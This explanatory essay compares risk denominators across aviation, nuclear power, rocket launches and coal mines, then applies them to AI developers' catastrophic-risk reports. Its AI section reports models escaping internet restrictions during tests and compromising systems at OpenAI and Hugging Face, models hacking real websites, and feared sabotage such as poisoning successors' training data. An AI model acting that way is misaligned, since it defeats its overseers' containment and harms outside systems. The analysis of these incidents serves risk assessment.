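For airliners, the usual denominator is the flight hour. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets lower probability limits for more severe failure conditions. A major condition, which significantly reduces safety margins, may occur at most about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is once in 10 million hours for a hazardous condition, which could kill a few people, and once in a billion for a catastrophic one, which would kill several people and usually destroy the plane. In addition, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, whatever its calculated probability.

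The FAA traces the figure to British regulators who certified Concorde in the 1960s. They started from a rate of about one severe accident per million flight hours and attributed roughly 10 percent of those accidents to aircraft systems, which gave one per 10 million flight hours. Checking that all possible failures together stayed below that rate was impractical, so they assumed a plane has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, one per billion flight hours.

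The International Federation of Airworthiness gives a higher starting rate than the FAA, with systems causing four accidents per 10 million hours. By its account, the target of one per 10 million was meant as an improvement, while by the FAA's it matched the existing rate. In both accounts, the limit for each failure condition depends on the assumption that a plane has 100 of them. A plane with 500, each exactly at its limit, would meet every individual target but have five times the intended accident rate. The FAA cautions that its values are not accident-rate goals, and that meeting the number isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

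The federation prefers hours to flights because "it is time of exposure to risk that relates best to our lives". That is debatable for air travel, where most of the danger comes near take-off and landing. An example on the website MathPages compares two systems on a plane that makes 10-hour flights. Each has a 1 in 100 million chance of catastrophic failure per flight, or 1 in a billion per hour. The first system's risk per flight grows with the length of the flight, while the second's stays the same however long the flight is.

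If the same systems go into a plane that makes 2-hour flights, the first still meets the target. The second has the same risk per flight as before, but its rate is now five in a billion per hour, which misses the target even with the factor of three that the FAA allows for imprecision.

### The 1 percent rule for pilots

Aviation doctors turned an hourly safety target into a yearly limit on a pilot's risk of sudden incapacitation, for example from a heart attack or a seizure. Under the 1 percent rule, which came out of British and European cardiology workshops in the late 1980s and early 1990s, an airline pilot loses their medical certificate if that risk exceeds 1 percent a year. The usual derivation has four steps.

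1. Allow one fatal accident per 10 million flight hours from all causes, and let incapacitated pilots cause 1 percent of them. That is one in a billion per hour.
2. Assume that incapacitation is dangerous only around take-off and landing, about 10 percent of flight time, and that the other pilot fails to take over safely in 1 of 100 such cases. One incapacitation in 1,000 then causes a fatal accident.
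3. Multiply one in a billion by 1,000. The pilot's chance of incapacitation may be as high as one in a million per hour.
4. Multiply by the 8,760 hours in a year. The result is 0.88 percent, which rounds to 1 percent.

The last step counts every hour of the year, not just flying hours, so a pilot at the limit who flies 900 hours a year has only about a 0.1 percent chance of collapsing in flight in a given year.

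Nearly all the tolerance comes from having a second pilot. If a pilot flew alone and any incapacitation in the air were fatal, the same target would allow a yearly risk of incapacitation of about 1 in 114,000. Hardly any adult could meet that limit, since Morrall put a 40-year-old's chance of dying in a year at about 2 in 1,000.

The limit also depends on the assumptions in step 2. If the other pilot failed to take over in 1 of 200 cases instead of 1 of 100, the limit would double. Stuart Mitchell and Anthony Evans argued in 2004 that conditions had changed enough for 2 percent to be a suitable modern equivalent. Some countries' regulators use no numerical limit. It is also disputed how well population statistics predict one pilot's risk.

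### Core damage per reactor-year

Nuclear engineers use core damage frequency, which is how often they expect an accident to overheat the fuel badly enough to damage the core. They express it per reactor-year, meaning one reactor operating for one year. The rate is too small to measure over any one reactor's lifetime, so engineers calculate it from models of how pumps, valves, power supplies and operators could fail together.

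A common benchmark for core damage is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. At that rate, the neighbours of one reactor face a 0.6 percent chance of core damage over 60 years of operation. A world fleet of about 440 reactors would average 0.044 such accidents a year, or one in about 23 years, with a 93 percent chance of at least one in 60 years.

Calculated frequencies are often much lower than the benchmark, and a former head of India's Atomic Energy Commission put the chance of an accident in India at "1-in-infinity". After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, *How safe is nuclear power?* (Rose and Sweeting, 2016) instead used the record of past core melts to estimate a rate of one per 3,704 reactor-years, or about one every eight years for 440 reactors.

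That estimate rests on very few events. By the early 2010s, the world had about 15,000 reactor-years of commercial experience, so the rate implies about four accidents. Counting Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima as one accident each gives one per 5,000 reactor-years, while counting the three Fukushima meltdowns separately gives one per 3,000. Rose and Sweeting's *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* discusses whether accidents at the same site are independent. The three at Fukushima weren't, because one tsunami caused them all.

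There have been so few accidents that the record is only weak evidence against the benchmark, but it is strong evidence against much lower figures. At an accident rate of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, the chance of three or more accidents in 15,000 reactor-years is 19 percent. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is about 0.05 percent. Raju (2016), in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents*, made a more formal comparison and concluded that the record rules out the industry's analyses at a very high confidence level.

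Rose and Sweeting looked for evidence that operators had learned from accidents over time and found little or none, depending on the database. This weakens one defence of the calculations, that operators have learned from past accidents. Another defence is that the accidents happened in older designs, and an average over past reactors can't refute a figure for one new reactor. The finding on learning is also uncertain. The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes no list of accidents, so Rose and Sweeting relied on lists from the *Guardian* newspaper and the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool. If minor accidents became more likely to be included in such lists over the years, that could hide real improvement.

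Sovacool also worked on *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016), a larger study of 216 nuclear accidents and incidents that measured severity by cost in dollars. It estimated that with 388 reactors there is a 50 percent chance of an event at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years. At a constant rate, that is one such event per 34,000 to 84,000 reactor-years. Rose and Sweeting's rate is 9 to 23 times as high, but the studies don't contradict each other because they count different events. Three Mile Island was a core melt, but it cost far less than Fukushima, whose cost *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016) put at $170 billion or more.

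The fuller version of the study, *Of disasters and dragon kings* (2017), compares cost with the official accident scale and a scale of radiation released. Both the cost and radiation data include a few disasters far larger than expected from the rest of the record. Estimates for such extreme events depend heavily on a handful of cases, which is partly why the range of 60 to 150 years is so wide.

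The reactor-year also counts every reactor equally, whatever its size. Replacing one 1,600-megawatt reactor with twenty 80-megawatt reactors would multiply the expected number of core-damage accidents by 20 if every reactor just met the same limit, although each accident would involve much less fuel.

### Expected casualties per launch

In the United States, a company may launch a rocket only if the expected number of public casualties is no more than 0.0001. Any one member of the public must also have no more than a one in a million chance of becoming a casualty, meaning someone who dies or needs at least a night in hospital. *Safety criteria*, in the online federal rules (eCFR), applies these limits to falling debris, toxic gas and distant blast effects, and protects people in aircraft separately.

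Until 2016, the FAA limited the risk from each of the three hazards separately to 30 in a million. It then replaced those limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The total allowed risk rose only from 90 to 100 in a million, but a rocket whose risk came entirely from debris could now pose more than three times as much risk as before. Returning from orbit has a separate limit, also 100 in a million.

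*Public Risk Criteria and Rationale for Commercial Launch and Reentry* (Wilde, 2014) calculated that a launch at the risk limit is as dangerous to people on the ground as 100 airliner flights. If every space mission in the world were at the limit, the paper's estimate was about one casualty in 50 years, which implies about 200 missions a year. American-licensed operations alone have since reached that number. The table uses counts and forecasts from the FAA (2026) and assumes that every launch and re-entry is at the limit.

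| Fiscal year | Launches and re-entries | Expected casualties a year | Average time between casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 64 | 0.0064 | 156 years |
| 2025 | 204 | 0.0204 | 49 years |
| 2036, low forecast | 282 | 0.0282 | 35 years |
| 2036, high forecast | 507 | 0.0507 | 20 years |

The highest risk the rule permits therefore more than tripled in four years, although the rule stayed the same. The actual risk may be much lower. According to the FAA's *1000 Commercial Space Operations Fact Sheet*, no licensed operation has injured or killed a member of the public. But even if each of 1,000 operations had posed the maximum risk, the expected number of casualties would be only 0.1, and the chance of no casualties would be at least 90 percent.

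The limit for individuals has the same gap. Cape Canaveral and the neighbouring Kennedy Space Center had 102 licensed launches in fiscal year 2025. Someone exposed to the maximum permitted risk at every launch would have had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious injury or death that year. Few people, if any, are likely to be exposed that much, but a per-launch limit doesn't prevent it.

### Limiting the total

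A limit per unit does not limit the total unless something also limits the number of units:

highest total allowed = limit per unit × number of units

*Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2023), the Range Commanders Council's advisory standard for American test ranges, limits expected public casualties to 1 in 10,000 per mission and 3 in 1,000 per year, so 30 missions at the full limit would use up the year's allowance. Cape Canaveral's 76 licensed launches in fiscal year 2025 would reach 2.5 times the yearly limit if each posed the maximum risk. To stay within it, they would have to average no more than 39 in a million expected casualties per launch. The yearly limit is weaker because ranges only "should" meet it, whereas they "must" meet the limit per mission.

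A yearly limit is harder to administer because it has to be divided among launches. If the first 30 launches use up the allowance by May, the 31st has to wait even though its rocket is no more dangerous than the earlier ones. A regulator could avoid this by tightening the limit per launch as traffic grows, but then a rocket that met the limit last year might not meet it this year.

There is also a case for letting total risk rise, since each additional launch brings benefits too. Airlines, for example, can add flights without having to show that total expected deaths stay constant. The argument is weaker when the people at risk get little of the benefit, or when a single accident would be intolerable. Total risk then matters most, and a limit per launch, per reactor-year or per AI model controls it only if the number of launches, reactors or models is known.

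## How AI developers and regulators express catastrophic risk

AI developers and regulators rarely put a number on catastrophic risk, but they still have to decide whether to judge one model, one training run, everything a company does, or the whole industry. Most AI documents specify one of these units but no period, whereas a nuclear limit per reactor-year specifies both.

### What each document judges

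Anthropic publishes a system card (a safety assessment) with each new model. The card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic, 2026) covers two configurations of one model. Anthropic also assesses its activities as a whole every three to six months under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), starting with its *Risk Report* (2026) in February. OpenAI sorts models by what they can do, using the levels in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

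Regulators express catastrophic risk in other units. Companies can voluntarily use the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law the same year.

| Document | Unit | When | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic system card | One model | At release | Words, such as "very low" |
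| Anthropic Risk Report | The company's models and activities | Every 3 to 6 months | Words, such as "very low" |
| OpenAI Preparedness Framework | One model's capabilities | Before deployment, and during development at the top level | High or Critical |
| EU Code of Practice | One model | Before it goes on the market | Tiers that the company defines |
| California's SB 53 | One incident | No fixed period | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |

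Anthropic says on its website that its Risk Reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the February ratings are in words. The company rated the risk of sabotage by its AI models as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel chemical or biological weapons as low with substantial uncertainty.

Ratings as broad as "very low" can hide a change of unit. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) covered all the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025. It found a very low but not fully negligible risk that misaligned models, meaning models with aims their developers didn't intend, would contribute to a catastrophe. Early in 2026, Anthropic gave almost the same rating to a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, agreed with the rating. The February Risk Report then gave that rating to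 sabotage across the whole company. The three ratings are nearly identical, even though the risk from all of a company's models can't be lower than the risk from one of them and could be several times higher.

A change of rating is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's summary of the Mythos 5 system card first described the alignment risk as "low", which the company corrected to "very low" in June 2026. In August, it raised its company-wide rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Without numbers, outsiders can't tell whether that step means the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

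The summary ratings also have no stated time period. Suppose "very low" means a 0.1 percent risk, and each Risk Report covers the time until the next one. The risk over ten years is then 2.0 percent if reports come out every six months and 3.9 percent if they come out every three months, although every report has the same rating. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August edition covers misalignment risk only from present models, including ways they might corrupt later ones. Anthropic could therefore rate its present risk as low while expecting more dangerous models within a year.

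### One company or the whole industry

In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic promised to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level regardless of what other companies did. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that society's risk depends on all developers together, and that the world could become less safe if one company paused while less careful rivals carried on. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI judges that being honest about such constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. GovAI thinks the change's benefit depends on how Anthropic implements it and how other companies react.

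Anthropic's Risk Reports assess marginal risk, which is what Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. They also assess what Anthropic calls "absolute" risk, which is the risk the industry would pose if every developer had models and practices similar to Anthropic's.

One developer's catastrophic risk can differ greatly from the industry's total, even when scaled up by the developer's share of users. Suppose five developers have equal numbers of users. A careful one poses a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe a year and the other four pose 0.3 percent each, so the total is about 1.3 percent. Multiplying the careful developer's risk by five gives 0.5 percent, which would be the total only if all five were equally careful.

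If the careful developer closed and its users moved to the others, the total risk would rise from 1.3 to 1.5 percent, assuming risk grows in proportion to users. The careful developer's marginal risk is therefore negative, which is the strongest form of Anthropic's argument. But if one of the careless developers closed and its users spread evenly among the remaining four, the total would fall only to 1.25 percent. Each careless developer could truthfully claim a marginal risk of 0.05 percentage points. These claims would add up to 0.2 points, although the four together pose a risk of 1.2 percent.

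Under Anthropic's policy, if the company finds that the industry-wide risk is high and relies heavily on the argument that its own marginal risk (the risk it adds to what others already pose) is small, it must analyse its competitors. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the Risk Report.

In the February report, Anthropic also used a relative measure to explain why it prioritizes sabotage. It was concerned with sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by 50 percent or more. A 50 percent increase adds 0.1 percentage points if the likelihood starts at 0.2 percent, and 10 points if it starts at 20 percent.

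### Capabilities, stages and single incidents

OpenAI's two capability levels describe what a model could do. A High model could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and needs safeguards before deployment. A Critical model could introduce unprecedented ways of causing severe harm, and also needs safeguards during development. Two models can both be High even if one has 1,000 vetted users and the other has 100 million members of the public. The safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a phrase that doesn't specify an acceptable probability.

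By August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting these rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company was also making decisions about units smaller than a model. It required its strictest security for particular workloads, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that it held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

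In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described three stages: research, internal deployment to employees, and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Each stage needs its own safety case, because an argument that a model is safe in a sealed test environment doesn't show that it is safe on an employee's computer.

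Reviewing each stage separately has the same weakness as limiting each rocket launch separately. If a company allowed a 0.3 percent risk at each of the three stages, a model that went through all three could pose a total risk of 0.9 percent.

California's definition of catastrophic risk depends on how deaths are grouped into incidents. A single incident in which an AI system contributes to 60 deaths meets the threshold, but 100 separate incidents that kill 40 people each do not, although they kill 4,000 in total. Anthropic's policy addresses much more severe harm, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses "systemic" for both catastrophic risks under the Californian law and systemic risks under the EU's. A statement that catastrophic risk is low can therefore refer to very different disasters.

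### Proposals for numerical limits

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, examines numerical limits on risk. Its example is a rule that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. The paper considers such thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably, so it recommends that companies use them to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. In 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, similarly proposed that developers start from a tolerance for risk, stated as a severity and a probability, and translate it into measurable limits on capabilities and safeguards.

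A limit on how much risk an AI system may add applies to each system separately. If each one may raise the yearly likelihood of a major cyberattack by 0.1 percentage points, 20 systems together may raise it by as much as 2 points.

Even the ratings in words are hard to verify. In a review of the February report's section on AI systems that automate research, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the catastrophic risk was very low. METR also said it would have been less confident in its agreement on Claude Opus 4.6 if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Six weeks without a major incident is useful evidence against frequent problems, but very weak evidence about a catastrophe with a rate of 1 percent a year, which would not occur in 99.9 percent of six-week periods.

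### Two companies with different release schedules

Suppose company A makes one release a year, with a 0.3 percent risk of catastrophe, and company B makes eight, each with a 0.1 percent risk. If the releases are independent, the cumulative risk over the year is 0.3 percent for company A and about 0.8 percent for company B.

| Period | Company A | Company B | Which looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
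| One release | 0.3% | 0.1% | A |
| One year | 0.3% | 0.8% | B |
| Ten years | 3.0% | 7.7% | B |
| A century | 26% | 55% | B |

Company A is three times as risky per release as Company B, but B makes eight times as many releases, so B's total risk is higher. The last row shows the risk B's policy would lead to if nothing changed for 100 years. This figure is a way to judge the policy rather than a forecast.

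A regulator who banned any release with a risk above 0.2 percent would stop Company A and allow Company B. A limit of 0.5 percent a year would allow A but require B to cut its yearly releases from eight to five. A could avoid the per-release limit without reducing its total risk by splitting its yearly release into three updates with a risk of 0.1 percent each.

Anthropic's policy partly guards against such splitting. Between Risk Reports, the company has to publish a separate analysis when it deploys a model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. Eight successive improvements of 10 percent therefore count as one improvement of 114 percent if the company has analysed none of the models in between. One such analysis, the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), covers a single model, Claude Mythos Preview. An earlier version of the policy, from October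 2024, required a full assessment after each fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of the scale of training, or after six months of accumulated improvements.

#### When releases are not independent

Company B's eight releases in a year may be versions of one model and could all share a design flaw, as in the example of the hospital pump used on 100 patients. If that flaw is the only danger and there is a 0.1 percent chance it exists, B's risk for the year is 0.1 percent instead of 0.8 percent. Company A is then worse both per release and per year. For B to be worse per year, its eight releases must together carry more risk than three independent ones.

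The true risk can also be higher than the formula gives. If each release's risk is really 0.1 percent, the total for eight releases can't exceed 0.8 percent, however they affect one another. But an assessor who examines each release alone may miss its effects on later ones. The dangers Anthropic considers include a model poisoning its successors' training data or leaving hidden weaknesses in code for them to exploit. If B's risk starts at 0.1 percent and rises by a fifth with each release, the total for the year is about 1.6 percent, twice the 0.8 percent for a constant risk.

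A release might also make later ones safer, for instance if people use the new model to find and repair security flaws. Nobody has enough data to estimate these effects for catastrophes, so the ten-year and century figures depend on an assumption no one can test.

### Risk before release

A rate per release leaves out harm that a model causes before its release, as happened several times in 2026. In July, OpenAI models got past internet restrictions during internal cybersecurity tests and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. On 20 September, another OpenAI model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The company suspended training work for the rest of the month, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς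 πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports.

Models can also cause problems while only employees have access to them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. The company's existing pre-deployment tests had not captured these failures, and it paused access while it developed better tests.

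In August, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, which it called Model 2, that it did not plan to release. A risk total that counts only released models leaves out any risk Model 2 poses.

Holding models back can make a company look riskier per release. Suppose a company trains four models a year, each with a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe before release and another 0.1 percent afterwards. If it releases all four, the total risk is about 0.8 percent a year, or 0.2 percent per release. If it releases only one, the total falls to about 0.5 percent a year, but the risk per release rises to 0.5 percent.

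| Policy | Risk per year | Risk per release |
|---|---|---|
| Release all four models | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Release one and hold back three | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The cautious policy reduces the yearly risk by more than a third but makes the risk per release 2.5 times as high, because each release includes the risk of training four models. If the company counted only the risk after release, both policies would have the same risk per release, 0.1 percent.

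Release dates can also be a poor guide to who is using a model and with which safeguards. Anthropic first deployed models with filters to block help with biological weapons in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not cover contractors' conversations for the next eleven months. An assessment that assumed the filters were always on would leave out these unfiltered exchanges, about 400,000 a day.

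Companies have begun to cover these earlier stages. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes assessments before deployment, during training and after deployment. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover internal models that pose significantly more risk than those in earlier reports, including at least any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. SB 53 requires large developers to send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, which reduces the risk during training but not the risk from employees' use of a finished model.

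### Counting incidents

An incident rate also depends on what counts as one incident. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, published in August 2026, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents (copies of a model working on tasks) took part. An analyst could count one attack, two affected companies, or about 700 agents that exceeded their limits.

According to thezvi, a review of Anthropic's past tests found 141,006 cases in which a model had unintended access to the internet, including three incidents in which models hacked real websites.

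| Measure | OpenAI's July attack | Anthropic's test incidents | Which looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of incidents | 1 | 3 | Anthropic |
| Share of agents or cases | 700 of 1,200 (58%) | 3 of 141,006 (0.002%) | OpenAI, about 27,000 times |

Neither row is a fair comparison between the companies. The first row omits other incidents that OpenAI has reported. In the second row, OpenAI's denominator is the agents involved in an episode that people investigated because it went wrong, while Anthropic's includes a huge number of cases in which the model attacked nothing.

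The 58 percent figure is also much less informative than a percentage from a sample of 1,200 would normally be. If the agents had acted independently, the usual 95 percent margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. But they worked in the same evaluation and exchanged messages, so one agent could influence hundreds of others. For predicting the result of the next evaluation, the effective sample size is closer to one than to 1,200. Treating the agents as independent is the same mistake as counting the three Fukushima meltdowns as three independent accidents.

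#### Detection and disclosure

Companies can count only the incidents they detect. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar noted that the company's earliest incident took place in April 2026 and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, so its count in June would have been zero.

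A company that searches harder for incidents can look more dangerous. If one company has ten incidents and detects two, while another has four and detects three, the second reports 50 percent more incidents despite having fewer than half as many.

Disclosure rules also affect the count. In September, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected behaviour by its models under a new framework, which covers incidents even if they caused no harm and were not part of a wider pattern. OpenAI cautioned that the reports were not evidence of how often such behaviour occurs, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026). The company had acknowledged some earlier incidents only after other people reported them, so a rise in reports after September could be due solely to the new framework.

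OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026) is an entry in a public database of AI incidents and hazards, but it records the publication of a risk report. If analysts counted such entries as incidents, a company could raise its own incident rate by disclosing its risks.

### From one query to a billion

Companies test models on thousands of queries and then deploy them to answer billions, so a harmful response can be too rare to appear in testing and still occur often in use. If 3,000 randomly chosen test queries produce no harmful response, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A model with a rate of 1 in 100 million would almost certainly produce no harmful responses in that test, but it would produce ten on average over a billion queries.

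As with the two companies, volume can reverse the ranking. A model that gives a harmful response to 1 in 10 million queries but answers a billion queries a day produces 100 harmful responses daily. A model with ten times that rate of harmful responses that answers only 10 million queries a day produces 10.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) describes a way to predict rare responses from small tests. The same query can produce a harmful response on one attempt and a harmless one on the next, so the researchers estimate each query's elicitation probability, p, the chance that it produces the behaviour in question. For a specific output, they can calculate p from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, even when the output is too rare to observe by repeated sampling.

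The method then has three steps.

1. Convert each query's probability into a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small values.
2. Take the highest-scoring queries in the test and fit a straight line that relates the score to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it.
3. Extend the line to the share 1 ÷ n. The score at that point is the forecast for the worst query among n.

As the number of queries grows, the worst query's chance of producing the harmful response can rise quickly. In an invented example, that chance is one in a billion for the worst of 100 queries and one in a million for the worst of 1,000. Extending the line through these two points gives the last three rows.

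| Number of queries | Chance that the worst query produces the response |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 460 |
| 1,000,000 | About 1 in 60 |

A tester who tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly not see the harmful response. But a million queries would include at least one that produces it about once in 60 attempts, and a user who found that query could keep repeating it.

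The researchers also forecast how many queries exceed a given elicitation probability, and the chance that a set of queries produces at least one harmful response. That chance is a cumulative risk in which each query has its own probability. The experiments covered behaviour such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and seeking power, and the forecasts could extend to about 1,000 times the number of queries tested. For misuse, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value.

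That accuracy is useful for deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards, but not for enforcing a precise limit. A 1,000-fold range is also much too small for some deployments, since a billion queries is 100,000 times as many as 10,000 test queries. The method assumes that test queries resemble real ones, an assumption that fails if attackers deliberately search for the worst queries or people start using the model for something new.

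A query is also a poor unit for measuring the risk from an agent that works for hours. If each action carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of going outside the agent's limits, a task with 500 actions carries a chance of about 1 in 200, assuming the actions are independent. To estimate the risk of catastrophe from the rate of harmful responses, an analyst would also need to know how often a dangerous answer reaches someone able and willing to use it, and how often that person succeeds. Jones and colleagues' method forecasts neither.

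## Who should choose the measure, and by what rule

Someone has to choose the denominator, whether it is a query, a reactor-year or a ton of coal. Writers on risk have proposed choosing it to suit the decision being made, reporting several measures side by side, combining them in a weighted index, or having the affected people negotiate the choice.

An invented case shows how these proposals differ. A regulator must license one of two designs for a coal mine that will produce 5 million tons a year. Design A relies on machines and employs 400 miners, while design B employs 1,500.

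| Measure | Design A | Design B | Which looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths of miners per year | 0.8 | 1.5 | B |
| Deaths per million tons | 0.16 | 0.30 | B |
| Deaths per thousand miners per year | 2.0 | 1.0 | A |
| Yearly chance of an accident that kills 20 miners | 1 in 100 | 1 in 500 | A |

Measuring risk per ton and per miner gives conflicting rankings of the two mines, as it does for 1950 and 1970 in the American coal figures, but here the regulator can choose either mine today.

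### Letting the decision fix the measure

A power company that needs a million tons of coal and wants as few deaths as possible should compare deaths per ton and buy from mine A. But a miner choosing between job offers from the two mines should go to mine B, because the relevant measure for that choice is deaths per worker.

The regulator is in a harder position, because the licence affects both. The two designs produce the same amount of coal, so the regulator might reason like the power company and license A, which saves 0.7 lives a year if the 1,100 people A doesn't employ are out of danger. If they all became loggers, at the American death rate for 2012, about 1.4 of them would die at work each year, raising A's total to 2.2. A keeps its advantage only if their other work kills fewer than about 0.64 per thousand a year. Most jobs are much safer than that, but the regulator still has to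 decide whether to count deaths in those jobs.

Even a narrow technical decision can leave several measures to choose from. *Evaluating the effect of risk metrics for supporting operational decision-making by autonomous surface vehicles* (Kristensen, Maidana and colleagues, 2025) compares risk metrics that an uncrewed vessel could use to plan its path. In simulations and in trials on a Norwegian fjord, the choice of metric influenced the route. *A Systematic Review of Risk Metrics for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Utne, 2025) notes that such systems need measures of both instantaneous and long-term risk. A short route past rocks could be more dangerous per minute than a long detour through open water, but less dangerous over the whole voyage.

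### Reporting several measures

Crouch and Wilson thought a good analyst should present both coal results to the decision-maker and let him choose. The analyst then couldn't make the choice for the mine regulator by leaving one result out.

Laird objected that this assumes the analyst has thought of every relevant measure. Nothing in the method of risk assessment ensures that, and an analyst can meet every professional standard while doing unimaginative work. If the analyst hadn't thought of the last row, the arithmetic in the other three would still be correct, but the regulator wouldn't know that A is five times as likely to have a disaster. The table also leaves out injuries, lung disease and risks to the mine's neighbours.

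This objection is sound, but it applies equally to the alternatives, because people can't weigh or negotiate over a measure that nobody has thought of. Checklists can help analysts notice measures they would otherwise miss. *Risk Metrics*, a page from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), defines "potential loss of life" (the first row of the table) and "individual risk per annum" (the third). It also defines "localized individual risk", the yearly chance that an unprotected person who stayed permanently at a given spot would be killed. Working through these definitions would at least remind an analyst to consider the neighbours.

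Laird also objected to Crouch and Wilson's description of deaths per ton as the national point of view and deaths per worker as a labour leader's. He thought this presented total harm as the public interest and the distribution of harm as the concern of a special interest. He traced the preference for totals to cost-benefit analysis, which adds up everyone's gains and losses and so tends to neglect large risks to a few people.

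He was right that those descriptions are not neutral. People who never go down a mine may still object to a design that exposes each of 400 miners to a 1 in 500 chance of death every year. The analyst can avoid the problem by reporting both figures without saying whose point of view each represents, but the regulator then has a table with two rows favouring each design and no rule for choosing between them.

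### Combining the measures in a weighted index

In 1984, Fischhoff and two colleagues argued that defining risk is a political act because the definition expresses someone's values about which harms matter most. They wanted those values to be explicit. For the mine, building the kind of index they had in mind could take five steps.

1. Choose the harms that count. The regulator picks miners' deaths per year, the risk to each miner and the chance of a disaster.
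2. Give each harm a scale from 0, for no harm, to 100, for the worse of the two designs.
3. Score the designs. Design A scores 53 for yearly deaths, 100 for individual risk and 100 for disasters. Design B scores 100, 50 and 20.
4. Give each scale a weight, so that the weights add up to 100 percent. The weight reflects how much a move from 0 to 100 on that scale matters compared with the same move on the others.
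5. Multiply each score by its weight and add the results:

risk index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃

| Weights for deaths, individual risk and disasters | Design A | Design B | Which looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 63 | 87 | B |
| 40%, 30%, 30% | 81 | 61 | A |
| 40%, 30%, 30%, with 100 on the disaster scale meaning 1 in 10 a year | 54 | 56 | B |

Fischhoff and his colleagues applied their approach to six competing energy technologies and found that which ones looked riskier depended on the definition of risk. In their view, the definition can properly change with the decision, the technologies and the person deciding, so an index built for one decision is not a general scale of danger.

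An index is useful partly because it shows how closely officials must agree on the weights to choose the same design. If yearly deaths get more than 58 percent of the weight and the regulator splits the rest equally between individual risk and disasters, design B ranks worse. Two officials who would give deaths 70 and 90 percent can therefore both support design A without settling their difference.

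The last row of the table uses the same weights as the row above, but the top of the disaster scale is now a 1 in 10 chance a year instead of 1 in 100. That cuts both designs' disaster scores to a tenth and reverses the ranking. A weight applies only to the scale it was given for, so anyone who changes the scale has to ask for the weights again. The index can also count harm twice, because the yearly deaths already include deaths in disasters. The weight on disasters should therefore cover only whatever makes 20 deaths at once worse than 20 separate ones.

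#### Where the weights come from

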